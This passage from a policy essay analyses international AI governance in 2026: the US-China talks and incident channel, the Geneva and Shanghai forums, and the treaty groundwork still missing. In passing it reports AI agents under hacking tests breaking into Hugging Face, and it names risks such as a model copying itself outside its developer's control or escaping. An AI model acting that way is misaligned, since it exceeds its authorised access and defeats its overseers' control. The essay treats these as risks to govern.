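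A crisis may also hurt one power and help the other. Wilkinson and colleagues think comprehensive rules are most likely after crises that harm all the major powers about equally. If one country lost control of its models and had to shut them down, its rival might see a chance to pull ahead. Forethought argues that a country whose AI gave it overwhelming power would have little reason to negotiate.

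Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of major AI crises are too large or too one-sided for any agreement to follow, 40% lead to an agreement, and after the remaining 40% governments do nothing and wait for the next crisis. The chance of an eventual agreement is then 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. This leaves a 33% chance of no agreement, almost twice the 17% break-even point. If preparation raised the share of crises that lead to an agreement from 40% to 70%, the chance of no agreement would fall to about 22%, which is still above the break-even point.

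These figures matter only if governments have a treaty they are willing to sign now. If they don't, preparing for a crisis is better than waiting for one unprepared, even for someone who thinks relying on a crisis is reckless.

### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

US and Chinese actions in 2026 are the first test of these arguments. The two countries' AI talks that year grew out of trade negotiations. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in September, the first time the two sides had done so within the trade talks.

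Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly the same except that the Chinese one keeps the word AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

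The two presidents agreed to no binding limits. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

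The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, they reached their understanding on human involvement in military AI. By his description, it covers all major operations, so it would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions the "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported, so it is doubtful that the presidents agreed on anything so specific.

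It is also unclear whether the new dialogue held its planned November session. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had still not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xiong's report nor Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne mention a session. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

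Other events that week were less encouraging. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

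The evidence so far mostly supports Leicht on limits, since neither power has accepted any. It also fits the prediction that leaders would reach narrow agreements through bargaining over other subjects. But the two governments created a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel without waiting for a catastrophe. Governments seem able to agree early on ways to communicate even when they can't agree early on limits.

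### Geneva and Shanghai

The United Nations gives countries outside the American–Chinese talks a forum. On 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty that offered poorer countries only restrictions would therefore probably attract few of them.

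Participants at a later meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe were cautiously positive about Geneva. Several saw it as a real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but its mandate covers no sessions after that. If an agreement deferred its permanent terms to this forum, member states would first have to extend the mandate.

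China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and Tanner and colleagues give no indication that it will limit frontier models.

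The United States has a different group of partners. At a June summit on Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Neither group sets safety rules that conflict with the other's, so they are not yet the rival treaties that Villalobos and Maas feared. But they make a common framework harder to arrange later, since each will have its own staff, members and favours to protect. The Chinese organisation might eventually give Beijing a way to bring its partners into a wider agreement, though.

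### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed anything

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a warning shot is enough to change governments' minds, this incident could plausibly have done so.

There is some sign that the break-in affected what governments discuss. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that in September Bessent wanted the United States and China to reach a common view of the main AI risks, including runaway agents. But officials might well have chosen that subject anyway. Bessent blamed the break-in on OpenAI's management and added that the labs could slow down whenever they liked. He was framing the event, in Wilkinson and colleagues' terms, as one company's failure rather than a common danger. That framing leads more naturally to lawsuits than to treaties. California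 sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times.

It is hard to find a national government that changed its position on binding limits because of the break-in. Trump opposed global rules four months later. Xi's call for human control repeats a phrase from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The multinational declaration of September called for binding oversight, but its timing alone doesn't show that the break-in was the reason. The effect may take longer to appear, since governments seldom announce a new treaty policy within months of an event.

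This is mildly discouraging for those who expect a crisis to create the will for a treaty. But the break-in was limited and caused no mass casualties, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to something worse.

### What has to be ready

To reach a postponed agreement quickly, governments will need ways to check compliance, a shared view of the danger, contacts in other governments and a draft text. They will also need the legal power to carry out what they sign.

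| Needed for a later agreement | Available in December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Workable methods for declared data centres and new chips | Joint American–Chinese trials; a way to find small hidden clusters |
| Shared assessments | Two international scientific reports; national testing institutes | Tests and danger levels that both powers accept |
| Channels of contact | Meetings between leaders; a dialogue; an agreed incident channel | Published rules on what to report and how to respond |
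| Drafted texts | Several full treaty drafts by researchers | Short modules that governments have reviewed |
| Power to act at home | Voluntary testing agreements in the United States | American legal authority to order a pause under a treaty |

Verification tools take the longest to build, so they are the riskiest part of an agreement to leave until a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, largely because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments, and in 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules. An AI equivalent would let American and Chinese engineers try their monitoring equipment in one ordinary data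 centre in each country, without requiring either side to reveal a frontier model or accept a cap.

Shared assessments are further along. Tanner and colleagues report that participants saw the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report converging on many of the same risks. But the two governments could accept both reports and still dispute whether a particular model was dangerous. Bessent expects them to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would be useful. They could go further by having testers in both countries evaluate the same open-weight model and compare results. There is some interest on the Chinese side, since the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world in July to pool their benchmarks.

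The incident channel needs rules about when to use it. EconoTimes quotes no official on who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. It cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche's warning that a technical accident could look like an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign an agreement on reporting nuclear accidents until 1971. AI negotiators should try to move faster. They could begin with a short list of incidents to report, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control or an agent that breaks into another country's power grid. Regular test messages would show whether each side responds.

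Many drafts exist, but most are complete treaties with new councils and agencies, which leaders in a crisis would have no time to negotiate. Leicht recommends narrow texts in the ordinary language of security or labour policy. For example, after an AI system escapes, one module might require governments to notify each other within 24 hours, a second might require the developer to preserve its records, and a third might pause similar training runs for 30 days. A government that rejected the pause could still accept the first two. Any compute threshold would soon be out of date, so it would be safer for the text to leave the number blank and name the body that will set it.

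A good treaty would achieve little if the governments that signed it couldn't enforce it. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, but it rules out any mandatory licence. The government's testing centre also depends on agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Congress could pass a law now that let officials pause a training run if a treaty required it, with a strict time limit and court review. The law would have no effect until the United States joined such a treaty, so it might be easier to pass than a cap.
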